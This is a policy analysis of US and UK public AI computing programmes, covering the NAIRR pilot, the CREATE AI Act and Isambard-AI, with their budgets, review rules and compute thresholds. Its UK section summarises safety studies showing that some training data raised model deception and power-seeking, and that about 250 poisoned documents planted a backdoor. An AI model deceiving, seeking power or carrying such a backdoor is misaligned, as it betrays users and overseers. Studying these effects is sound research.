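On 2 June 2026, Trump issued *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up early government access to what it called covered frontier models. The Congressional Research Service describes this oversight as voluntary. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days to assess a model, but the final order allowed less time and ruled out requiring a licence or advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

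After Biden's order ended, California used the same 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Anthropic supported the law but called the figure a starting point. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

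A public machine could pass a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The $90 million system would do so in about four months, and a system bought for the same money in late 2026 would take about eight weeks if operations per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.3 a year. But Anthropic's proposal covers models from large AI developers, so a university team would probably remain exempt. The exemption would then depend on who trained the model, because the size of the run would no longer distinguish a university from a company.

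## What the United States built after 2023

Biden's order told NSF to start a pilot of the NAIRR but gave it no money to do so. NSF therefore assembled the pilot from supercomputers that its earlier grants had paid for, contributions from other agencies, and whatever companies would donate. The pilot opened in January 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years. It was still running in the autumn of 2026.

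### Public machines and donated ones

Katie Antypas, who headed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, counted 14 federal agencies and 26 companies and non-profits taking part in it after the first year (*Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, 2025). The agencies ranged from the Department of Defense to the patent office. The donors included the main cloud companies, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and three leading model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

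*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for prospective applicants, lists the federally supported machines. The table gives their total number of GPUs.

| GPU | Number | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,360 | 608 in Texas, 456 in Illinois |
| A100 | about 900 | 400 in Illinois, 360 in Indiana |
| A40, V100 and RTX 5000 (older or less powerful) | about 1,230 | 400 in Illinois, 360 in Texas |

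If one H100 counts as three A100s, the top two rows are equivalent to about 5,000 A100s. The Task Force's targets work out to 7,000 to 9,000 for its first round of machines and 21,000 to 27,000 for the mature system. Scientists can also get time on some of the machines in the table through ACCESS, NSF's older system for sharing its computers, so the pilot had only part of this capacity. But the table leaves out what companies and the Department of Energy supplied, and Antypas noted that they were involved in the largest computing awards.

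The companies gave computing time, credits, software, datasets and training. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the GPU rental firm Voltage Park put its gift at one million H100-hours. That equals running about 114 chips for a year, enough for two or three training runs the size of BLOOM. Antypas called the partnership model very advantageous because it offered researchers more kinds of equipment and expertise than the government could have alone.

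Using the donated computing still cost public money. NSF paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to support research groups on Nvidia's donated cloud service, according to *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* (Smith, 2024). Donors could also stop giving. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services as "on pause", leaving Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park as the cloud providers.

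In 2021 critics feared that a public resource would subsidise the big cloud companies. In the pilot, companies that donated computing time subsidised the resource instead. But the critics also worried that researchers would come to depend on the companies' platforms, and that worry applies at least as much to donated computing as to purchased computing. A government that buys computing has a contract, while a researcher whose donated cloud access is paused has to move the project elsewhere.

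### How projects won time

Applicants write a proposal of no more than three pages, which at least two reviewers read. Reviews take place about once a month. A committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies a resource then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants should hear within three months and must use their time within a year. Those who want a quick trial on a single machine can fill in a form and get an answer within two weeks, much as the Task Force had proposed.

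The reviewers of research projects have six criteria:

- how well the project fits the pilot's focus areas
- whether the team is ready to make progress soon
- whether the method is feasible
- whether the team needs the pilot's resources
- what relevant experience the team has
- whether it has justified the amount it wants

Reviewers do not have to cut a good proposal just because one machine is full. Under the pilot's 2024 rules, given in NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff will move the project to another suitable machine if one is available.

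### Demand and results

By early 2025, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit partner. If every GPU in the table ran nonstop for the pilot alone, together they would supply about 31 million GPU-hours a year.

Antypas counted just over 600 requests by April 2025, so the average request was for about 165,000 GPU-hours. The Task Force had planned on 4,000 for a typical user. Requests overstate need when computing time is free, and applicants may ask for more than they expect to get. Each request also comes from a team, and a few very large ones probably pull up the average. Still, a fortyfold difference supports the suspicion that the Task Force's budget, which it based on the use of older scientific machines, underestimated what researchers would attempt.

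About 350 of the 600 requests had succeeded by then. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources from agencies and 172 were using resources from industry, with some using both. Antypas also reported that 80 per cent of the partners' resources were in use. The other 20 per cent sat idle while researchers were asking for far more GPU time than the pilot had. This suggests that some of the partners' contributions were not what applicants wanted.

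NSF counted over 400 research teams and educators in the pilot's first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900, in all 50 states, for the first two and a half years, so the monthly rate over the last 12 months was roughly double the earlier rate. The Task Force had hoped to support 50,000 people with its first machines. That figure is not directly comparable with the pilot's counts, because a team has several members and a class has dozens, but NSF itself refers only to thousands of "innovators and students".

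These counts of activity cannot show whether the pilot changed anyone's research. A useful evaluation might compare successful applicants with similar teams that narrowly missed out, which the pilot's review records should make possible. Antypas wrote that a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessment. In September 2025 NSF was still looking for someone to design the measures of success, through a call for proposals titled *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The measures it suggested included patents, start-ups, jobs and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. None would count how often researchers found a fault in a company's model, although one of the NAIRR's four official goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust".

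### Scrutiny of models and scrutiny of users

NSF's figures break projects down by scientific field, size and state, so they don't include the share that studied safety or tested models. Such projects were eligible. The first of the pilot's six focus areas includes interpretability, security and trust, alongside AI methods for scientific discovery, and the slides for applicants suggest benchmarking existing models "for capabilities, security, and trust". Two of the four projects that Antypas highlighted in a talk were of this kind. One studied how to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training, and the other tested the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models. The remaining two concerned farming and wildfires. Four examples chosen for a talk don't show the share among all 350 projects, but the pilot publishes an abstract of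 every award, so a reader could work it out from those.

Researchers also got access to companies' models. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI under model services, and the pilot gives researchers tokens and credits as well as machine time. GovAI had asked for a broader interface in 2022, and this access is the easiest part of it to provide. It lets researchers study how a model behaves, but not its internal workings or its training.

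NSF separately funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is closer to GovAI's full idea. It lets scientists examine and alter the internal workings of models with up to a trillion parameters while the models run on shared machines. Its operators need a copy of each model, so in practice scientists can use it to study models that developers have published but not the strongest closed models.

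The matching process makes it awkward to test a donor's model. Applicants who ask only for government machines may keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but those who want a company's credits may not. A team that hopes to expose a flaw in a model may therefore have to show its plans to the developer first. The slides do not suggest that any company has blocked a project this way, and the developer has an ordinary reason to see the request, since it is providing the credits. A public body could remove the problem by buying the credits itself.

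None of the six criteria covers what a finished model could do. Larger or more complicated requests may get more than two reviewers, and according to the slides, applicants should show that they have worked at a similar scale before, but these checks test whether a project will succeed. With about 80,000 H100-hours, half the size of the average request, a biology team could train a model on DNA sequences using more than 10²³ operations, the threshold above which Biden's order had required reporting. Voltage Park's gift alone would cover a dozen such runs. The pilot requires researchers to make their products openly available.

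The pilot relies on its reviewers, who are scientists and would presumably object to an obviously dangerous proposal, and on most of its projects being small. GovAI proposed closer risk review for larger allocations, which would have added a question to a form that two people were already reading.

### The CREATE AI Act

NSF could run a pilot on its own authority, but a law would make a permanent resource backed by several agencies more secure. Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker and Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023. The bill would have given NSF one year to establish the NAIRR. It followed the Task Force's plan for an NSF office, an outside operator and a steering committee of federal agencies, and would have served much the same users as the plan proposed.

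The bill's text changed twice in the next two years. A Senate committee replaced the original in December 2024, and the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) prints both versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new bill in March 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

| | Senate, July 2023 | Senate committee, December 2024 | House, March 2025 |
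|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI named in the purposes | "Safe, reliable, and trustworthy" | "Trustworthy" | "Strategic development" of AI capabilities |
| Review and audit of projects for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil rights in that review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing set aside for safety, privacy and similar topics | "A significant percentage" | None | "A significant percentage" |
| Outreach | Groups underrepresented in science | Groups underrepresented in science | General, to raise participation |
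| Interface for structured access to models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donations from companies | In kind | In kind | Cash, services and property |
| Money authorised | No sum | No sum | No sum |

The House bill's language suits a Republican Congress, and its list of purposes does not mention safety. But Obernolte and Beyer kept the stronger safety provision, which the Senate committee had removed. It requires NAIRR staff to favour projects on safety, security, privacy and similar topics whenever demand exceeds supply, which on the pilot's figures would always be the case. The Task Force's plan had reserved nothing for such work.

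However, the House bill sets no number for "a significant percentage", and the favoured topics include any that show a project is in the public interest, which most academics could claim of their work.

All three versions would also make GovAI's idea of structured access a minimum legal requirement, though only if Congress provides the money. None ties the safety review to a project's size. The closest they come is letting officials set stricter security requirements and user controls where the security risk is greater.

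The new provision on donations is a single sentence and does not specify what a donor may ask for in return. The pilot already accepted services from companies, but with cash donations a developer could help fund the body that decides who gets to examine its models.

### Why there was no law

Nobody seems to have strongly opposed the CREATE AI Act. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, but the full Congress did not act before its term ended in January 2025, and the bills lapsed. On 25 June 2026 the committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to 0, after Obernolte replaced its text to make what the committee called conforming and technical changes. Its endorsers included IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB2385*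 (2025), lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors.

Obernolte told the committee that without the resource, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, and that researchers needed it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). At the same meeting, the committee approved another of his bills, which would establish the government's AI testing centre at NIST in law and give it $20 million a year. Access and oversight therefore advanced in separate bills, and only the bill for the testing centre specified a sum.

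In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also published a draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first part covers the governance of frontier AI, and it would also establish both the NAIRR and the testing centre in law. But it would override many state AI laws for three years, and the House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support the draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). This was risky for the NAIRR, which almost everyone on the committee liked, because it was now in the same bill as the override of state laws, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

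In late September 2026, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs. By December Congress had still not passed the CREATE AI Act, and the House bill will lapse, as its predecessors did, unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The pilot probably made the law less urgent. Members of Congress could already point to projects in every state, and a bill without funding would not have given those projects more chips.

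### An operations centre and regional hubs

The Trump administration kept the NAIRR, although it had revoked the order that started the pilot. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended building a long-term operation, which NSF's call for proposals two months later described as "lean and sustainable". NSF made the award on 1 September 2026, giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, $35 million over five years. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, had been a member of the Task Force.

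The new NAIRR Operations Center corresponds to the operating entity in the Task Force's plan. It will build a single website for the whole resource, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply it, help users, and take over the pilot's work in stages. NSF will review the center after two years and may renew its award for another five years.

NSF also barred the centre from using the money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions to choose who supplies them. Under the Task Force's plan, those competitions would have distributed most of the budget.

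Some new hardware may come from elsewhere. On 4 August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists to give researchers in each region more computing power and train people to use it. The Texas centre is building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large supercomputing facility for all the sciences that should open in fiscal 2027. NSF has described it as a key element of a future NAIRR.

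Allen and Taufer point out that NSF's award for ACCESS is due to end in 2027, while the Operations Center is deciding how a permanent NAIRR will work, and they ask whether universities with few resources will be able to use whatever replaces the old system. Free computing is also of limited use to researchers who have lost the grants that paid their students. Allen and Taufer report that the number of new NSF grants fell by about 20 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, when only 19 per cent of applications succeeded, down from 26 per cent.

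### Money against the plan

The Task Force had asked for about $440 million a year. The sums that followed are hard to add up or compare with that figure because some were cash for the NAIRR, some were gifts, and some were for machines that serve many other purposes.

| Kind of money | Item | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The Task Force's whole budget | $2.65 billion over six years | $440 million |
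| Sum authorised in the CREATE AI Act | None | – | – |
| NSF award for the NAIRR | Operations Center | $35 million over five years | $7 million |
| NSF programme that will work with the NAIRR | Regional hubs | $100 million | $20 million, if spread over five years |
| NSF awards with wider purposes | National Data Platform, for finding and sharing research data | $24.5 million over five years | $5 million |
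| | Leadership-Class Computing Facility | about $457 million | $76 million, if spread over six years |
| Donations | Computing time, credits, software, staff time | No cash total | – |

The fairest single comparison is between the Operations Center and the similar operating entity that the Task Force proposed. The Task Force wanted $60 million a year for that entity after the first year, and the centre will get $7 million. The two amounts do not cover the same work, because the centre's duties are narrower and other grants currently pay the teams that handle applications and support users.

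For the resource as a whole, the Operations Center, the hubs and the data platform together come to about $32 million a year, or 7 per cent of the plan. Adding the entire Leadership-Class Computing Facility raises that to about $108 million, a quarter of the plan, but this counts too much because the facility will serve every science. Both totals leave out the cost of running the older machines in the pilot, which NSF pays through other awards, and everything the companies gave.

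Better chips have made up some of the difference. At the rate of improvement Sastry and colleagues estimate, a dollar in 2026 buys two or three times as much computation as it did when the Task Force reported. But the Task Force's plan allotted $375 million a year, 85 per cent of its money, to competitions to buy and run new machines, and that part of the plan still has no direct successor.

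## What the United Kingdom built after 2023

The British government bought new machines, whereas the American pilot ran on computers NSF had already paid for and on what companies donated. In November 2023, on the first day of the international AI Safety Summit it hosted, the government tripled the budget of the AI Research Resource from £100 million to £300 million, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder. The money bought more than twice the 3,000 accelerators the review panel had asked for, but the full resource opened two years after the panel's deadline.

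### Two machines and a cancelled third

The larger machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the university offered in July 2023 to host 3,000 GPUs. A few weeks later, officials asked for the largest system the site could power. The site, a car park on a science park, had up to 5 megawatts, and the manufacturers, HPE and Nvidia, fitted 5,448 chips within that limit. The machine's size therefore depended more on the available electricity than on an estimate of what researchers needed.

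Each chip joins an ordinary processor to an H100. If an H100 counts as three A100s, Isambard-AI is equivalent to about 16,000 A100s, roughly three times the capacity of the federally supported machines listed for the NAIRR pilot. That list leaves out what companies and the Department of Energy supplied. The UK has a fifth as many people as the US. The hardware and its prefabricated building cost £225 million, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the total to pass £300 million with five or six years of electricity and staff.

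They also expected the whole system to be in production by the end of 2024. The first 168 chips were running in March 2024, but the system did not formally launch until July 2025.

Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is smaller and uses about 1,024 Intel accelerators. In 2026 Cambridge added a successor, Zenith, built with AMD chips in a £36 million upgrade. The companies involved say it has six times Dawn's performance, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*.

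The exascale computer, which the panel had wanted by 2026, was delayed. The Conservative government chose Edinburgh as its site in October 2023. Labour won the election of July 2024 and a month later shelved £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, saying the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. The Conservatives disputed this. Bristol and Cambridge kept their machines. In June 2025, most of a year after shelving the Edinburgh project, Labour revived it with up to £750 million.

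### What the safety institute was promised and what it used

In November 2023 the UK government also promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of the most advanced models, priority access to the Bristol and Cambridge machines. The Taskforce was to use them to study dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The machines would also support the new AI Safety Institute, which took over the Taskforce's work and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither the NAIRR Task Force's plan nor the American pilot guaranteed a safety body access to its computers.

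*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out three jobs for the institute: testing advanced models, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute is not a regulator and has no authority over whether a company releases a model.

For more than a year, the institute had priority access to only a small amount of computing power. In July 2024, about 400 of Dawn's chips were serving early users and Isambard-AI was still under construction, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even with Isambard-AI's first 168 chips, the resource had fewer than 600 chips.

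The recorded use comes from after that. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, a set of ten case studies from the first year, includes two on AI safety:

- Geodesic Research, a non-profit, worked with the institute on whether stories about dangerous AI make a model misbehave. It trained language models from scratch on data that included invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Bad examples produced more deception and power-seeking, and good ones had the opposite effect even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.
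- The institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many malicious documents an attacker must slip into the training data to plant a backdoor. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. About 250 documents were enough at every size they tested.

The institute also gives others access to computing. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic's researchers credit the institute with giving them access to Isambard-AI and write that the work would have been impossible otherwise.

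Bristol gives GPU-hours for four of the ten projects but not for either safety project, so the institute's share is hard to judge from outside. The compute for one training run can be roughly estimated. The largest model in the backdoor study had 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or 16,000 hours on one H100 at 35 per cent of its rated speed. All of Isambard-AI could do that in three hours. A university group with four H100s would need more than five months, and the study required many runs.

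These are the controlled training experiments that supporters of public computing had wanted. Querying a finished model could not have answered either question. The experiments are also relevant to companies, since every developer of large models trains on web text. But neither study checked a company's claim about a particular model, and Anthropic was a partner in one of them.

It is less clear where the national security tests would run. DSIT argued that only governments could run them, because they require very sensitive knowledge. Yet *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on Isambard-AI's security, puts the machine in Official, the lowest of the government's three classification tiers. Work that needs secret material about weapons would have to run elsewhere, and tests of a company's closed model would mostly run on the company's own servers.

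The 2023 promise was therefore kept for the institute's research, but there is much less evidence that the machine helped it test companies' models. The institute also invited companies to contribute cloud computing for the Alignment Project, its fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, according to the UK government.

### The evaluation of November 2026

In February 2025, five months before the AI Research Resource formally launched, the consultancy London Economics won a contract of about £265,000 to evaluate it. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists the aims the evaluation was to test: better access to compute, more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI, and "safer AI".

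The government published the results in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that London Economics called the speed of construction "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. In a survey, the vast majority of users thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two-fifths credited the resource with a new innovation, product or service. Salmon also describes gains in skills and in partnerships between universities and industry, but reports no finding on safer AI.

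The survey is weak evidence of the machines' effect, because it covered people who had received free computing and left out those whose applications failed. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, cites another survey with the same problem, in which 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users reported in May 2026 that they were doing work they could not otherwise have done (Olson (2026), *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*).

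Unlike the American pilot, UKRI's 2026 call for large projects decides some awards partly by lottery among applications that reviewers have placed in the same band. Comparing the winners and losers of that draw would be a better test of what the computing itself added, because chance separated them.

London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, though demand was beginning to strain it. Bristol, however, reports that by July 2026 Isambard-AI had served around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, and that every call for applications had been oversubscribed. Both can be right, because a call may run out of its fixed budget of hours while other parts of the machine are free. That spare capacity has since gone. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, above the 80 per cent at which the review panel had considered a system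 close to full.

Much of the new demand comes from companies. Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups, can also give them time on the public machines. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if every chip ran constantly. The fund responded by doubling the start-ups' allocation. Academic research now gets about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time, and when the machine is full, any increase for companies has to come out of that share.

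A companion report put the return on Britain's AI computing investments at £6 for every £1 of public money. Another, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimated demand, but its figures, as Salmon gives them, are inconsistent. Technopolis put current British demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year, which would keep about four million H100s running nonstop, and expected 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet around 15 per cent of current demand, but 15 per cent of 33 billion hours is about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The 15 per cent may be a share of users or of survey answers, in which case it does not measure the volume of computing. Technopolis warned that its survey probably overrepresented people who already used the national machines.

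Its more useful finding is that university researchers do just under a third of their computing on national facilities. These facilities matter more to them than to industry, which relies heavily on commercial clouds.

### Twentyfold by 2030

The UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025 committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* (Werner, 2025) gives the target as a rise from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" (10¹⁸ low-precision operations per second). The figure of 21 is Isambard-AI's speed in 8-bit numbers.

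The target is equivalent to about 109,000 chips like those in Isambard-AI, slightly more than the 100,000 that Anthropic suggested for the American public sector in 2022. Anthropic now has access to more than twice as many in a single data centre.

At Isambard-AI's price, the additional 399 exaflops would cost about £4.3 billion, over four times what the government has set aside. Cheaper chips could close the gap. If operations per dollar double every two to two and a half years, hardware bought five years after Isambard-AI would cost between a quarter and a sixth as much per exaflop, reducing the total to between £750 million and £1.1 billion, before running costs. The pledge is therefore achievable only if the government buys most of the hardware near the end of the decade. A target counted in low-precision operations will also become easier to meet as manufacturers improve low-precision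 speed faster than other kinds of performance.

Progress so far is modest. Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch. The main addition is Zenith, which is six times as powerful as Dawn. Even if each of Dawn's Intel chips were as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, which overstates their speed, Zenith would provide about 24 exaflops and bring the total to a little over twice the starting point. Bristol's team wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite, where Olson reports that it has secured ten times as much electrical power.

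### Who gets time, and what reviewers ask

In 2023, Whittlestone and colleagues asked for tiered access, with stricter conditions on larger allocations. The rules UKRI eventually wrote partly meet that request.

Applications for the smallest awards, made through the Gateway route, need only a light review by one member of staff. The reviewer checks whether the project is in scope, whether access would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about its compliance information (UKRI, 2025). At the other end, applicants to UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) review up to five of one another's proposals each and score them on four criteria: the likely results, the project's ambition, the team's need for more computing, and ethics and responsible research, including how the team will manage any problems.

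The table converts the awards into operations, with the assumptions used above for American machines.

| | Gateway | AI open access call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Up to 10,000 | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
| Operations | Up to 1.3 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Time to use them | 3 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Reviewers | One official | Other applicants |
| Questions about harm | Compliance concerns | One criterion in four, on ethics |

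Larger allocations bring more scrutiny, which explicitly covers ethics, unlike the American pilot's six criteria. But most of the extra review concerns scientific quality. Within the large call, a project of 50,000 hours and one of 1.4 million face the same ethics question. Nobody has to test the finished model or show it to an outsider, and the reviewers are scientists from many fields who may know little about how a model could be misused.

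UKRI could add a stricter check to a procedure it already has. In an earlier call for medium-sized projects, it withheld the full award until a team had shown that its software would run well at scale, for example by using its first 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI used this pause only for a technical test, but the same pause would let somebody examine an early version of a worrying model.

All users sign access agreements. If they appear to have broken the conditions, the host university may investigate and they can lose access, according to a second minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister was answering a question about copyright, but these remedies apply to any breach. Sastry and colleagues saw them as the advantage of providing computing instead of cash, though the remedies work only if the conditions prohibit the dangerous use.

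### A public machine above a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

With the same assumptions, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, crossing the EU threshold after 61 days. (One government call for applications gives 5,444 chips, a difference too small to affect these estimates.) They would need about 20 months to reach Biden's threshold of 10²⁶. The largest machine that the American plan could have funded would have reached only 7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

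Britain is outside the EU, but the EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. A British start-up that sold such a model in France would have the full duties. A university team that trained one on the same machine solely for scientific research would be exempt.

In practice, UKRI's ceiling on awards keeps every project in the open call below the threshold. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours is less than a fifth of the threshold, and crossing it would take 7.9 million, almost all of the 8 million available in the call. UKRI did not design the ceiling as a safety measure and could raise the limit without consulting anyone who works on AI risk. It also reserves the right to pause ordinary users' access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements".

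Isambard-AI also weakens one argument for overseeing AI through its hardware, which is that large clusters are hard to hide. That is true of clusters with 100,000 chips, but Isambard-AI draws less than 5 megawatts and stands in a room that Olson compares to half a tennis court. A private cluster of the same size could train a model above the EU threshold in two months without attracting much notice from grid operators or in satellite images.

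The award ceiling is high enough for a biology project to pass a threshold as low as the 10²³ operations in Biden's order. UKRI's call offers far more than that for engineering biology and medical research. One project has probably passed it already. The company Prima Mente received one million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for Pleiades 2, a model meant to identify subtypes of Alzheimer's disease from fragments of brain cells in the blood. That is 13 times the old American threshold, although the order would have applied only if most of the data were biological sequences.

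Pleiades 2 also shows how an operator can check a developer's numbers. Bristol describes it as a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 80 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. But a million GPU-hours could have supplied at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, even at the chips' full rated speed, so the model presumably uses only a small part of its network for each token, or was not trained on all the data at that size. The university can check the description against the machine's records, but a regulator who had only the description might have put the model in the wrong category.

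The present arrangement will not last if the government meets its 2030 target of a resource twenty times as large. At a single site, that resource could cross the EU threshold in three days. Its rated speed would slightly exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster. If UKRI increased its largest awards in proportion, a single project could use 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its applicants would answer only the one question about harm that applicants for 50,000 hours answer today.
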